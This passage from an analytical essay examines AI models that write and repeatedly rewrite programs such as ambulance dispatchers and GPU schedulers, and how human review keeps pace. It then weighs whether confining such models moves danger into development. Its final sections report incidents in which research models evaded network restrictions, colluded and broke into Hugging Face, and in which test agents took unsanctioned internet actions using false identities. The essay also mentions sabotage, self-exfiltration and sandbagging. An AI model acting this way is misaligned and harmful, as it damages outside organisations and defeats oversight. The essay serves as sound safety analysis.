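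Stricter definitions don't fully solve this. Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat only when it is considered by itself. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) excludes "trivial agents", which include any system that counts as an agent only because someone has credited it with a goal that every action satisfies equally well. A non-trivial agent has to behave differently in at least two situations. The frozen program fails this condition because its rule never changes, but the carpenter and the chair still meet it.

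Degrees of agency are more informative than a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, how many kinds of change it can handle, and how many different goals it can take on. They contrast a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that grows thicker fur over evolutionary time. A carpenter adapts to a few kinds of change and makes only furniture, while a frontier model can rewrite a dispatcher in minutes and then write a trading system. Both are part of a creation process, but the label "agent" matters much more for the model.

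### People, tests and budgets

The process that creates a dispatch program also includes the call records, a simulator, a test budget and the staff who approve the result. When the program adapts to a closed bridge, any of these might be responsible. The causal method suggests a way to find out which, because it changes one variable while holding the others fixed and checks what else changes.

Suppose a dispatch service marks a bridge as closed in its records and keeps its simulator, budget and reviewers the same. A coding agent that reads the records would probably propose rules that avoid the bridge. In a single-edit loop, the model may propose much the same edits as before, while the outer program keeps those that score well without the bridge, so the adaptation comes mostly from ordinary software that people can read. In a third case, the closure affects neither the model's edits nor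 the scores, and a reviewer rejects every program that uses the bridge. The finished dispatcher may be identical in all three cases, but only the first depends on an opaque model's judgment, and only the third would fail if the reviewer were absent.

The same method can show whether a generator adapts to its reviewers. Staff could tell it that reviewers now check only the first twenty lines, change nothing else, and see whether the later lines get worse. Kenton and colleagues analyse a related case, in which a human can override a system's actions. Such a system generally does better by taking account of how the override works, so a generator that works towards a score on installed programs would generally score higher by taking account of how its reviewers work.

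The people and models that create a program may work toward different goals, in which case calling them one agent is misleading. Jørgensen and colleagues tested when a group can be treated as one agent by simulating five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and compared two predictions of the new levels, one from a model that treated each country as a single agent and one that assumed nothing would change. The single-agent model's error was 88.6% lower than the no-change forecast's when each country took the median vote, and 95.0% lower under a more elaborate voting system, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves. When a random citizen decided for everyone, its error was 9.3% higher. By analogy, a review board with consistent standards may form something like one agent with the generator whose programs it reviews, whereas a service where whoever is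 on shift approves the program may not.

### Programs that adapt on their own

Some programs can work without their generator being run again. Three versions of the mouse program show how much this varies, assuming the second and third can detect where the cheese is.

| Program | Original world | Cheese moves (q = 0.1) | Ice changes (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
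| Step towards the cheese | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Step towards the cheese, but reverse after mostly landing on the wrong side | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75, once it has noticed |

The second program's rule still works when the cheese moves, because the cheese's position is one of its inputs. The program fails when its steps start to have the opposite effect, the kind of change that the causal definition emphasises. The third program detects this change and reverses its actions. It is a strong candidate for an agent in its own right, even if its generator no longer exists.

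Abel and colleagues' point about adaptivity applies here, because whether the third program changes its policy depends on what counts as the policy. It does if the policy is the program's current behavior, but not if the policy is the program's full text, which contained the reversal from the start. A reviewer can accept either description, as long as the review covers the program's behavior both before and after the reversal.

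Several fixed programs may interact, for example one that dispatches crews, one that sets shifts and one that chooses hospitals. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that parts that never adapt can't together form a non-trivial agent, provided that the combined description keeps every distinction in what the decision depends on, and that every change it allows can be produced by some change to the parts. This gives some reassurance that a collection of frozen programs won't form such an agent, but the programs can still cause harm, for example by leaving one district without ambulances. The proof no longer applies once a part learns or a generator rewrites one.

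A rival definition could class even a frozen program as an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which description accounts better for a system's behaviour: a direct rule from inputs to outputs, which makes it a device, or a goal that it pursues, which makes it an agent. They start with even odds and update them on what the system does:

probability of being an agent = G ÷ (G + D)

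G is how probable the observed behaviour is if the system pursues some goal, and D is how probable it is if the system follows some direct rule. In one version, a description's weight doubles with each bit it is shortened. If the best rule takes 100 bits to write down, the best goal takes 90, and both predict the behaviour perfectly, the odds in favour of an agent are about 1,000 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the borderline, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. "Send the nearest crew" would be a similar case. They treat the part of AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead differently, because its direct description is a huge list of numbers, while its goal is to win at Go. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the same frozen network would not be an agent unless its training process were counted as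 part of it.

Kenton and colleagues criticise this approach because it considers only what a system does, so it may wrongly classify the lucky rock as an agent. It also reveals little about a system with very few possible behaviours, like the mouse that only goes right. But it is useful to someone reviewing a finished program. If the shortest accurate account of a program is a list of its rules, reading the rules is a good way to predict what it will do. If the shortest account is a goal, as it might be for a dispatcher that compares thousands of plans before each call, the reviewer will learn more by asking what would score well on that goal in untested situations.

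## What happens when the program is rewritten often

Once staff have read a frozen program and deleted a bad rule from it, the rule stays deleted and nobody needs to read the program again. When a generator supplies a new version, staff have to read that version too, and it may contain the bad rule again. Organisations still have good reasons to ask for new versions, because a frozen program doesn't adapt when conditions change.

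### Why fixed programs go stale

Some changes are easy to notice, such as replacing hard disks with solid-state drives, which usually requires a new rule for ordering disk requests, as Dwivedula and colleagues point out in their 2025 work on caching. Other changes happen without warning. A caching rule can get worse while the hardware and the goals stay the same, because people request different files from a web server at different times of day.

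*AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan et al., 2026) measured how much work is lost when a scheduling policy doesn't suit the traffic on computers that run language models for many users. The study tuned one policy for steady traffic and another for bursts, then tested both on traffic that changed from one to the other. The steady-traffic policy completed 40% less work per second than a policy that always suited the current traffic, and the burst policy completed 35% less. The test had only five time steps and one large shift, so losses on a typical day would probably be smaller.

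A program can also fit one setting so closely that it doesn't carry over to another. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rules on disputes about damaged parcels at a large Chinese logistics company. After 22 days of refinement, it was right in 79.6% of the cases the team had developed it on. On 139 cases from a different sample, it was right in 74.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6, given no rules, was right in 82.7%.

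### Three times to compare

The regeneration interval is the time between one version of a program and the next one the generator writes. Its effects depend on the change time, which is how long conditions stay close to the ones the generator studied, and the review time, which is how long a person needs to read a version, test it and decide whether to install it.

Suppose the generator takes S minutes to write a version, a reviewer takes V minutes to approve it, and a new version goes live every R minutes. The data behind a version are S + V minutes old when it goes live, and S + V + R minutes old when its successor replaces it. If conditions change every C minutes, the program keeps up only if:

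S + V + R ≤ C

An organisation can shorten R by hiring more reviewers to read different versions at the same time. This doesn't shorten V, because each version still has to wait for its own reader. If V is longer than C, every version arrives too late, no matter how many reviewers there are.

| Regime | How the times compare | What the generator does |
|---|---|---|
| The program stands alone | Conditions hardly change during the program's working life | Designs once and leaves |
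| Reviewed releases | Writing, review and the regeneration interval together take less time than conditions take to change | Designs repeatedly, and people decide on each version |
| Review falls behind | Conditions change faster than a person can review a version | Either waits while the program goes stale, or supplies versions that nobody has read |
| Steering in steps | Each version lasts for only a few decisions | Comes close to making the decisions itself |

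Arrangement C for the ambulance service, in which the model rewrites the dispatch program whenever conditions change, can fall into any of the last three regimes. Suppose the model takes ten minutes to write a version and staff take 30 minutes to review it. If a bridge closes for six weeks, the new program is ready after 40 minutes and is useful for the rest of the closure. If a hospital stops taking emergencies for five hours, the new program covers the last four hours and 20 minutes. If an accident blocks a road for 20 minutes, the road reopens before staff finish the review. For short disruptions like this, the service can either install new versions without waiting for review or use a program that takes live driving times as an input and doesn't need rewriting for every accident.

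The fewer decisions each version of the program makes, the closer arrangement C comes to arrangement A. A service with 100,000 calls a year receives one about every five minutes, so a program that lasts a year makes 100,000 decisions, one that lasts a day makes 274, and one that lasts ten minutes makes about two. A generator that knows which crews are free and writes a program for the next two calls is almost choosing the ambulances directly. Reviewing such a program is also much less informative than reviewing a rule that will last a year, because the reviewer learns how the service will handle two calls, not a year's worth, and then has to start again with the next version.

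When the generator rewrites a live program at short intervals from recent results, each version affects real calls and also shapes the records the generator uses to write the next one. In Demski's terms, the process changes from selection to control, and the generator and its program act as one system.

### A system that rewrites its own scheduling code

The clearest example so far is Autopoiesis, which Jiang and colleagues presented in April 2026. It manages clusters of GPUs, the chips that run language models. Each cluster needs a plan that assigns models to chips, splits large models across several chips and routes users' requests. When traffic changes, a new plan can help, but the cluster keeps running on the old one until the new one is ready. Moving models between chips then slows the cluster down further.

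In Autopoiesis a short piece of code, the serving policy, handles all this. It has two functions. One decides whether conditions have changed enough to justify a new plan, and the other produces the plan. A conventional system changes its plans but keeps the same policy. Autopoiesis also rewrites the policy, in a continuous loop:

1. The live side of the system runs the current policy and records recent requests and the number of available chips.
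2. When the rewriting side has finished its previous search, it takes a snapshot of this recent record.
3. A language model edits the best policies found so far. Its instructions explain the trade-offs and show where earlier candidates lost time.
4. A simulator replays the snapshot with each candidate and calculates how long the work would have taken.
5. If the search finds a better policy, the rewriting side hands over the code, and the live side loads it at its next routine check without interrupting any requests.

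The score in step 4 is the total time to finish the recorded work:

total time = first planning + first serving + the sum, over each later change of plan, of (serving on the old plan + moving models + serving on the new plan)

In one example from the paper, the original policy changed plans twice and took 44.8 seconds. An edited version that made five quick, small changes took 33.5 seconds, and another that made one thorough change took 50.0 seconds. The language model receives these times with a breakdown for each stage, so it can infer that frequent small changes suit the current traffic.

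No person takes part in the loop. Time limits stop searches and candidates that run too long, and the simulator eliminates candidates that crash or score badly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still write policies that run without errors but make wrong decisions.

They tested the system on three clusters, each against an existing system whose policy people had designed.

| Cluster | What varied | Existing system | Average cut in total time | Largest cut |
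|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 identical GPUs | Traffic | DistServe | 27% | 31% |
| 64 GPUs of four types | Traffic | HexGen | 30% | 33% |
| 24 to 64 GPUs, as a cloud provider took machines away and returned them | Number of GPUs | SpotServe | 44% | 53% |

The average over the three clusters was 34%. On the first cluster, Autopoiesis spent 65% less time than DistServe on planning and moving models during volatile traffic, in exchange for 2% slower serving. Before the traffic settled down, the loop installed a policy that spent 10% more time on planning and moving, which made serving 22% faster.

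These figures don't show how much of the gain came from rewriting often. Some of it came from having a model tailor the code to a particular cluster, which a generator could do once. In a separate test on two fixed snapshots, a policy from the same search cut planning time from 120 seconds to nine, with plans less than 3% worse. A fairer test of the loop would compare it with a policy that the model wrote once and never revised. In the third experiment, the record of changing cluster size lasted only two minutes, which is shorter than a full search, so the result is probably better evidence of the policies' quality than of the loop's ability to keep pace.

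The searches were nevertheless fast. On the second cluster, they took under ten minutes to settle on a policy when traffic was volatile and under eight when it was stable. Jiang and colleagues also tried a warm start, in which a search begins with the best candidates from the previous one. This cut search time by 79% on average and up to 83%, but saved no time when conditions had changed too much for the old candidates to be useful. The system doesn't seem to need the most capable models either. According to the main text, GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, wrote the policies, although the paper's table of settings lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

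### How much reading the loop would require

Suppose the operator of such a system wanted a person to approve every version, and that each review took 30 minutes. A ten-minute cycle produces:

- 24 × 60 ÷ 10 = 144 versions a day
- 144 × 0.5 = 72 hours of review a day

That is three people reading around the clock, or nine eight-hour shifts. If warm starts cut the cycle by 79%, to 2.1 minutes, the figures become:

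- 24 × 60 ÷ 2.1 = about 686 versions a day
- 686 × 0.5 = about 343 hours of review a day

The operator would then need 43 shifts. These figures are upper limits, because the loop installs a version only when it beats the current one. But 30 minutes may be too little, because the settings allow a code length of up to 50,000, presumably in characters, which would be more than a thousand lines.

One reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each version can read 16 in an eight-hour day, which allows one new version every 90 minutes over 24 hours. To approve all 144 in the same eight hours, the reviewer would have three minutes and 20 seconds for each, or 42 seconds with warm starts.

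Reviewers could save time by reading only the changes. A version from a warm start may differ from the last one by one threshold, which a reader can check in a minute. But a long series of small changes can produce a program that nobody would have approved in one step. If each version of a dispatch program moves one more crew from a quiet district to a busy one, every change looks reasonable until the quiet district has no crews.

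Even with enough reviewers, review delays the program. If a search takes two minutes and the review takes 30, the program is based on data that are 32 minutes old by the time it is approved. Because review accounts for almost all of that delay, an operator who wants the program to keep up will be tempted to drop the review first. In their later paper on Vulcan, Dwivedula and colleagues say that manual review is impractical when a system generates code at scale. They rely instead on the guarantees of their restricted language, Anvil, which rule out crashes but not bad decisions.

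### A different program for every setting

Reviewers can face many versions even if no single program changes often. PolicySmith, the 2025 system that generated Dwivedula and colleagues' caching rules, is designed to write a separate rule for each context, meaning a combination of workload, hardware and goals. For caching, they defined a context as one recording of requests and one cache size. When they later tested 17 existing caching algorithms on 106 recordings, no algorithm was the best on even half of the recordings.

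PolicySmith asks a model for 25 candidate rules, scores them and shows the model the best two found so far. It does this for 20 rounds, producing 500 candidates. One search took 5.5 hours of processor time, and the model fees for eight searches came to about $7. At that price, a company could afford a new rule for every customer.

Suppose a supplier writes dispatch programs for 200 ambulance services and updates each one monthly. Each service has a comfortable month between versions, but the supplier issues 2,400 versions a year, or about one every three hours and 40 minutes. Reviewing each version for 30 minutes would take 1,200 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job. If each service reviews its own program, it has only six hours of reading a year, but it may have no one qualified to do it.

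The gains from such close tailoring may be modest. Eight of the generated rules matched or beat all the existing algorithms on the recordings they came from, and some also did well on others. One beat every existing algorithm on 48% of the 105 recordings in its collection. But when Dwivedula and colleagues considered an ideal system that always picked the best rule, adding the generated rules to the existing ones increased its advantage over a simple baseline by only 2%.

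PolicySmith relies on an outside trigger to start the search for a new rule. A person can start it after an obvious change such as new hardware, or monitoring software can start it when performance drops. The old rule keeps running, with worse results, until the new one is ready. Over time the searches could build up a library of rules for other software to choose from. This is a useful compromise for safety because staff can read each rule once, and switching between approved rules takes no further review. It doesn't help when no approved rule suits the conditions.

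### Code that nobody needs to keep

Under some proposals from 2026, nobody reviews the code. People maintain a specification, a precise description of what a program must do, and a model writes the program from it whenever someone needs it. The program is then disposable, like the machine code that ordinary programming tools produce and almost nobody reads.

*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) traces the idea to the application generators of earlier decades. In one of them, GeneXus, developers described a company's data and business rules, and the system wrote the Cobol, Java or C# code, which developers didn't read. GeneXus followed fixed rules, so the same description always produced the same code. A language model may produce different code each time, so each version needs an independent check that it does its job.

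Di Santi tested this with rules about who may access what. A model wrote ten programs in a low-level language close to machine code, each from the same fixed specification without seeing the others. All ten passed a common set of tests, which included 1,000 random requests. The specification determined the right answer to every request, so the test program could check each one. Di Santi warns that a specification may omit an important requirement, and that a program can then violate it without any human noticing, because people don't read the code.

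Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, address the gap by rejecting any specification that leaves the model a choice. In their programming language, people write only statements about the result. For the largest number in a list, two are enough: the result is in the list, and no number in the list is greater. The model must write the program and also prove that the specification allows only one answer. In symbols, for every valid input x and all outputs a and b:

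if spec(x, a) and spec(x, b), then a = b

The model must also prove that an answer always exists and that its program produces that answer. Separate software checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model or read its code. Henniger and colleagues note that the model still controls things the specification doesn't mention, such as speed, and could deliberately make a program slow for some inputs. A bug in the checking software would also leave the model unsupervised.

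With this method, the regeneration interval stops mattering to safety in one respect. If a specification allows only one answer for each input, a model can rewrite the program every minute without changing which ambulance any caller gets. For the same reason, rewriting can't adapt the program to a new situation. The rule "Send the free crew with the shortest estimated drive, and the lowest-numbered crew if there is a tie" has one answer per call, and it stays the same when the city's needs change. Adapting to those needs requires a new specification, so the interval that matters becomes the time between versions of the specification. If people write them, review time limits the pace again, although a specification is usually shorter than the code. If a model writes them from recent results, it is again adapting the system to those results, but through the specification instead of the program.

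### Tasks that seldom need rewriting

A program often becomes outdated because it contains a fact that it could have read as input. A mouse program that steps towards the cheese works wherever the cheese is, while one that says "go right" needs replacing when the cheese moves. Dwivedula and colleagues' scheduler for cheap cloud machines works the same way as the first program. One general rule beat all the existing methods they compared it with, with up to 4.9 times the savings. For caching, however, they needed specialised rules.

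Dispatching ambulances may be more like the scheduler than the caches. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) compares several fixed rules for choosing an ambulance and deciding where it goes afterwards. One rule had the lowest average cost at every fleet size except 12 ambulances, where an older rule did slightly better. A city that buys more ambulances might therefore be able to keep its rule. The comparison varies the size of the fleet, but a city may change in other ways.

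Frequent rewriting can also make results worse. *EvolveTrade* (2026) describes a language model that trades shares and a second model that regularly rewrites the first model's prompt in light of recent results. This is a prompt rather than a program, but the study directly varied how often it was rewritten, over three separate months of trading in 2025.

| Time between rewrites | Average return | Sharpe ratio (return relative to its ups and downs) |
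|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 0.16% | 1.92 |
| 3 days | 0.97% | 3.25 |
| 5 days | 1.78% | 3.67 |
| 7 days | 1.54% | 3.50 |

Daily rewriting did worst, probably because one day's profit or loss is mostly luck. Three months of trading is a small sample, and in one of those months the version rewritten every five days lost 6.6% while a similar trader with fixed instructions lost 4.7%. Still, weekly rewriting gave nearly the best results, and a person could easily read one new set of instructions a week.

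The same problem would affect an ambulance service that judged versions of its program by their results on real calls. Suppose waiting times have a standard deviation of five minutes. The average wait over n calls then has a standard error of 300 ÷ √n seconds. An error of ten seconds requires 900 calls, which take more than three days to arrive. A generator that rewrites the program every ten minutes would react to two calls at a time. Autopoiesis reduces this difficulty by replaying the same recorded traffic with every candidate, but its designers warn that too short a record makes the policy fit momentary noise. Too long a record produces a policy for average conditions that may never occur.

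Ordinary software runs the parcel-dispute program's 1,193 lines with no calls to a model. Human auditors still decide every case, so the company can see where the program was wrong. Five or more similar errors trigger a revision, which typically changes one or two rules and must pass a test on past cases. During the 22-day deployment, a human curator wrote the rules. In separate tests, models diagnosed the errors and revised the rules, and a full cycle cost $5 to $10, compared with about 70 hours of experts' time.

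Zha and colleagues also tried giving Claude Opus 4.6 the cases that the rules couldn't settle, as they arose. Accuracy fell by 1.0 points on the development cases, 2.9 on new ones and 4.3 on the most recent week, because the model rejected too many claims. So even where conditions were changing, using a live model did not remove the need to revise the rules. The program's own accuracy of 77% to 80% is a small improvement on approving every claim, which would have been right in about 75% of cases. That accuracy may also be overstated, because the auditors saw the program's recommendation before deciding, which could have made them agree with it more often.

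### Work that moves back to ordinary code

As models improve, steps in a system can move away from the model as well as to it, as Bloomberg, the financial information company, found. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns to update old code. One moved C++ projects to a newer build system (the software that turns source code into a working program), and the other changed how the company packages its Python programs.

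At first a model sorted the Python projects into types. It sometimes put the same project into different types on different runs, so the team replaced it with a lookup in a prepared list. For the C++ projects, the model only extracted facts from the old build files, and fixed templates wrote the new ones. An ordinary conversion program handled one standardised group of 1,877 projects without a model. But when the team upgraded from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, it relaxed some of its hand-written preparation of the data. Its rule was to give models more of the writing, and it never let them check results.

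These campaigns proposed one change to each of thousands of programs, rather than thousands of changes to one program, but they show what happens when writing is fast and approval is slow. The system opened 2,333 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a program's owners can accept or reject. The model took an average of 48 seconds per C++ project, or about 27 hours for all 2,039 C++ proposals. At least two months after each was opened, the owners had accepted 34.2%, rejected 8.1% and left 57.7% undecided. For the Python proposals, they had accepted 10.5%, rejected 21.8% and left 67.7% undecided.

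The work wasn't urgent, which explains part of the delay. Differences in checking probably explain part of the gap between the campaigns. The pipeline had already built and tested each C++ project, so a reviewer could start from a version that worked, but a faulty Python package might fail only once its owners were using it. Reviewers also have to test and install the code and risk being blamed for a failure, and an estimate of 30 minutes for reading leaves most of that out.

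### What keeps the loop open

A loop is closed when the results of one version feed into the next and the next installs itself. An organisation can keep the loop open by putting a delay or a person somewhere in it. The cost in performance depends on how long the program runs in conditions it doesn't suit:

share of work lost = loss while mismatched × response time ÷ change time

Suppose the 40% loss from Jiang and colleagues' test applies until the program is replaced, and a person needs an hour to notice a change, request a new program and approve it. The organisation would lose about 0.24% of its work if conditions changed once a week, and 20% if they changed every two hours. A closed loop that responds in ten minutes would cut the 20% loss to about 3%, but would make almost no difference when conditions change weekly.

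The simplest way to delay new versions is to release them on a schedule. *InvEvolve* (2026) does this for stock control, where a model writes readable code that decides how much to order. At fixed points, the system checks recent performance, searches for a better policy and uses it until the next point. Between releases, the program can't respond to a shift in demand unless its rule allows for one. With weekly releases, a new version arrives on average three and a half days after a change. If the new conditions last 30 days and the old version gets 40% less work done in them, the organisation loses nearly 5% of its work over that period. A schedule doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the code before its release.

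With a human trigger, no new version appears until someone asks for one. This does little harm after an obvious event such as a bridge closure, but can do a great deal when performance declines slowly and nobody notices. Monitoring software can reduce that harm by raising an alarm and leaving the decision to a person. Releasing new versions automatically, with a way to restore the old one, is a weaker safeguard than a human trigger. *OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) describes a closed loop that tests each new policy against the current one, releases it for later tasks and restores the old policy if results get worse. This limits the damage from a bad version, but only after some damage has occurred, and only if it shows up in the measurements.

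Organisations can also limit what the generator sees. In *HELIOS* (2026), a system that manages cloud computing resources, the model works offline and receives measured scores, costs, rule violations and service interruptions for each earlier program. The winning program then runs behind fixed safety limits. An ambulance service could go further and give its generator only records at least three months old. The generator could still learn how the city's needs vary by season, but it couldn't tailor its programs to current events.

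That restriction leaves the generator without information it needs. Bloomberg's team first gave its model only source code for the Python packages. The team then added records of which programs ran in practice and which components they loaded, and came to regard this information as essential. Some components mentioned in the code were needed only for tests, and others that the programs used didn't appear in the code. The team didn't measure the improvement in a controlled test, so nobody knows how much the restriction would have reduced accuracy.

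## Whether the danger moves from deployment to development

An ambulance service can read each dispatch program a model writes, delay its release and limit how often new versions appear. These measures guard against a bad program, but they have no effect during the months when a developer trains the model, tests it and starts using it internally. Design-time confinement governs what people let a finished model do, so it can't prevent harm the model does earlier.

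### How a model can do harm before release

The best-known statement of this problem is METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published it in January 2025, when many developers' safety policies concentrated on testing models before public release. That approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. METR argued that a company can endanger outsiders just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. It compared such companies to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take precautions long before anything leaves the building.

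One threat is theft. Someone who copies the files containing a model's parameters can run the model without following the developer's rules. If the developer had confined the model to design work, the thief could connect it to live systems the same day. METR pointed out that this risk is hard to reverse. A company that stops using a model ends the risks of using it, but someone can still steal the files for as long as they exist.

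Keeping a generator off the market probably doesn't make it easier to steal. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) consider an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and say it may be harder. But they expect internal models to become more attractive targets if they pull further ahead of public ones.

Employees are another threat. Developers keep versions of their models without the usual safety filters, for research and testing, and an employee with access to one could use it to plan a cyberattack. A company policy limiting the model to writing programs would not stop this, because a cyberattack can consist of programs. METR added that society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems, even if they break no rules.

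The model itself may also pursue goals that nobody intended. METR gave the examples of a model sabotaging research, copying its own parameters to outside computers, and persuading or coercing people to help it. METR noted that this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to confine. Delaney and colleagues add subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability.

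### Risk that stays and risk that grows

Critics of confinement might say that it moves the danger from deployment to development. That combines two claims. One is that confinement leaves development risk unchanged, because a developer has to train and test the generator whether or not it is later confined. The other is that confinement makes development riskier.

Suppose a model that dispatches ambulances live causes 8 units of expected harm in use and 2 units in development, and that confining it to design work cuts the harm in use to 1 unit.

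| Case | Development | Use | Total | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confinement | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| Confinement, development risk unchanged | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Confinement, development risk doubled | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |

In the middle row, most of the remaining danger is in development, although development is no more dangerous than before. Even in the last row, the total danger is half what it was before confinement. With these numbers, confinement would have to more than quadruple development risk to do more harm than good. If harm in use started at 2 units instead of 8, doubling development risk would cancel the gain.

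Harm from training and testing that a developer would have done anyway would be evidence that development risk stays the same. A model that nobody planned to deploy is a particularly good case, because a decision about deployment can't explain what the model did.

Evaluating the claim that confinement adds risk requires comparing developers that confine their models with developers that don't. The claim might be true in three ways.

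Confinement could move danger into development by increasing internal use. If customers can't use a model directly, its developer may do the design work for them, in long sessions with broad access to the company's own computers. There could be fewer sessions, but each would be riskier. An ambulance service with 100,000 calls a year would need 100,000 short sessions under arrangement A, where the model decides each dispatch live, and perhaps one long project under arrangement B, where it writes a program once. Suppose one short session in a million leads to a serious unsanctioned action, compared with one design project in a thousand. The expected number of such actions is then 0.1 a year under A and 0.001 under B. Confinement would look worse only if a design project were more than 100,000 times as risky as a call, or if the developer ran a great many projects. It would therefore be useful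 to count incidents per task completed as well as per session.

Confinement may also add risk by leaving fewer outsiders able to examine the model. Delaney and colleagues note that a model that stays inside a company never gets the outside testing, audits and public scrutiny that come with a launch. Whether this applies to a confined generator depends on who operates it. Outsiders can study the generator if ambulance services can use it to write programs, but they see little beyond the programs if the developer keeps the generator and sells only what it produces. If faults went unnoticed for longer in unreleased models than in released ones, that would be evidence of added risk.

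Finally, one generator may produce many artifacts. If a supplier's generator tends to plant a hidden flaw and the supplier uses it to write dispatch programs for 200 ambulance services, the flaw could reach all 200. A single live model serving all of them would have the same reach, so confinement doesn't create this concentration, but it can make the flaw slower to remove. The supplier can withdraw a live model in one step, whereas the 200 installed programs keep running until somebody has checked each one, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes per program. Confinement does make the flaw easier to find, because a reviewer may spot it in a program but has little chance of finding it in a model's parameters. If the same flaw turned up in programs for unrelated customers after review, that would be evidence of added risk.

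### An unreleased model that broke into another company

In May and June 2026, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, OpenAI gave the models no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. Some of them got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

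In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. Agents stuck on hard tasks reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. An unreleased research model drove most of this activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had designed as a product, played a smaller part. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 joined the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

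OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking activity, to measure the most the models could do. It also left out the standard instructions and automatic review of actions that apply to the models its customers use. Its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs but not these tests.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or its customers' data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious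 but its immediate consequences limited, and wrote that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

Hugging Face was the worst of many cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models during training and evaluation. Some agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services.

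Staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, one team noticed the models reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting. During those weeks, the models were on their developer's own computers, not in a customer's network. The people who saw the early signs didn't explain their significance to those who could have stopped the work.

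### A government test with the internet open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests other organisations' models. In late July 2026 it gave seven models hacking challenges on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

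This happened in testing, but with a different set-up from OpenAI's. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped, and it had switched off the developers' hacking filters. It watched for unusual network traffic in general, but had no monitor built to follow the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

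The behaviour varied widely across models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier one left online. AISI also says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

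### Whether a program-writing model would do the same

Both incidents happened during hacking tests, and a generator that writes ambulance programs has a very different task. A model told to break into software may treat breaking into more software as part of the assignment.

The tests were also unusually frustrating. OpenAI's had 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that unsolved group. Errors in some of AISI's instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge by the permitted route, though AISI notes that agents sometimes went beyond what was permitted even when they had what they needed. An ordinary design task with an achievable target gives a model less reason to look for another way. But design targets aren't always achievable, and nobody knows in advance whether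 a dispatch program can cut waiting times by 60% without cheating.

The safeguards missing from the tests matter even more. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with its customers' standard set-up, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but that estimate may be generous because OpenAI had improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident. A generator with all these protections would be much safer than the models in the tests.

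However, the working conditions of a design job are close to those of the tests, as this comparison shows.

| | OpenAI's tests | AISI's tests | A coding agent designing a dispatch program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hack into software | Hack into a simulated network | Write rules that shorten waits |
| Tools | Runs its own code | Runs its own code | Runs its own code |
| Network | No direct internet access, but could install software packages | Open internet | At least software packages, often more |
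| Intended output | A test answer | A test answer | A program for staff to read |
| Length | Days in some cases | Many steps without supervision | Hours or days |

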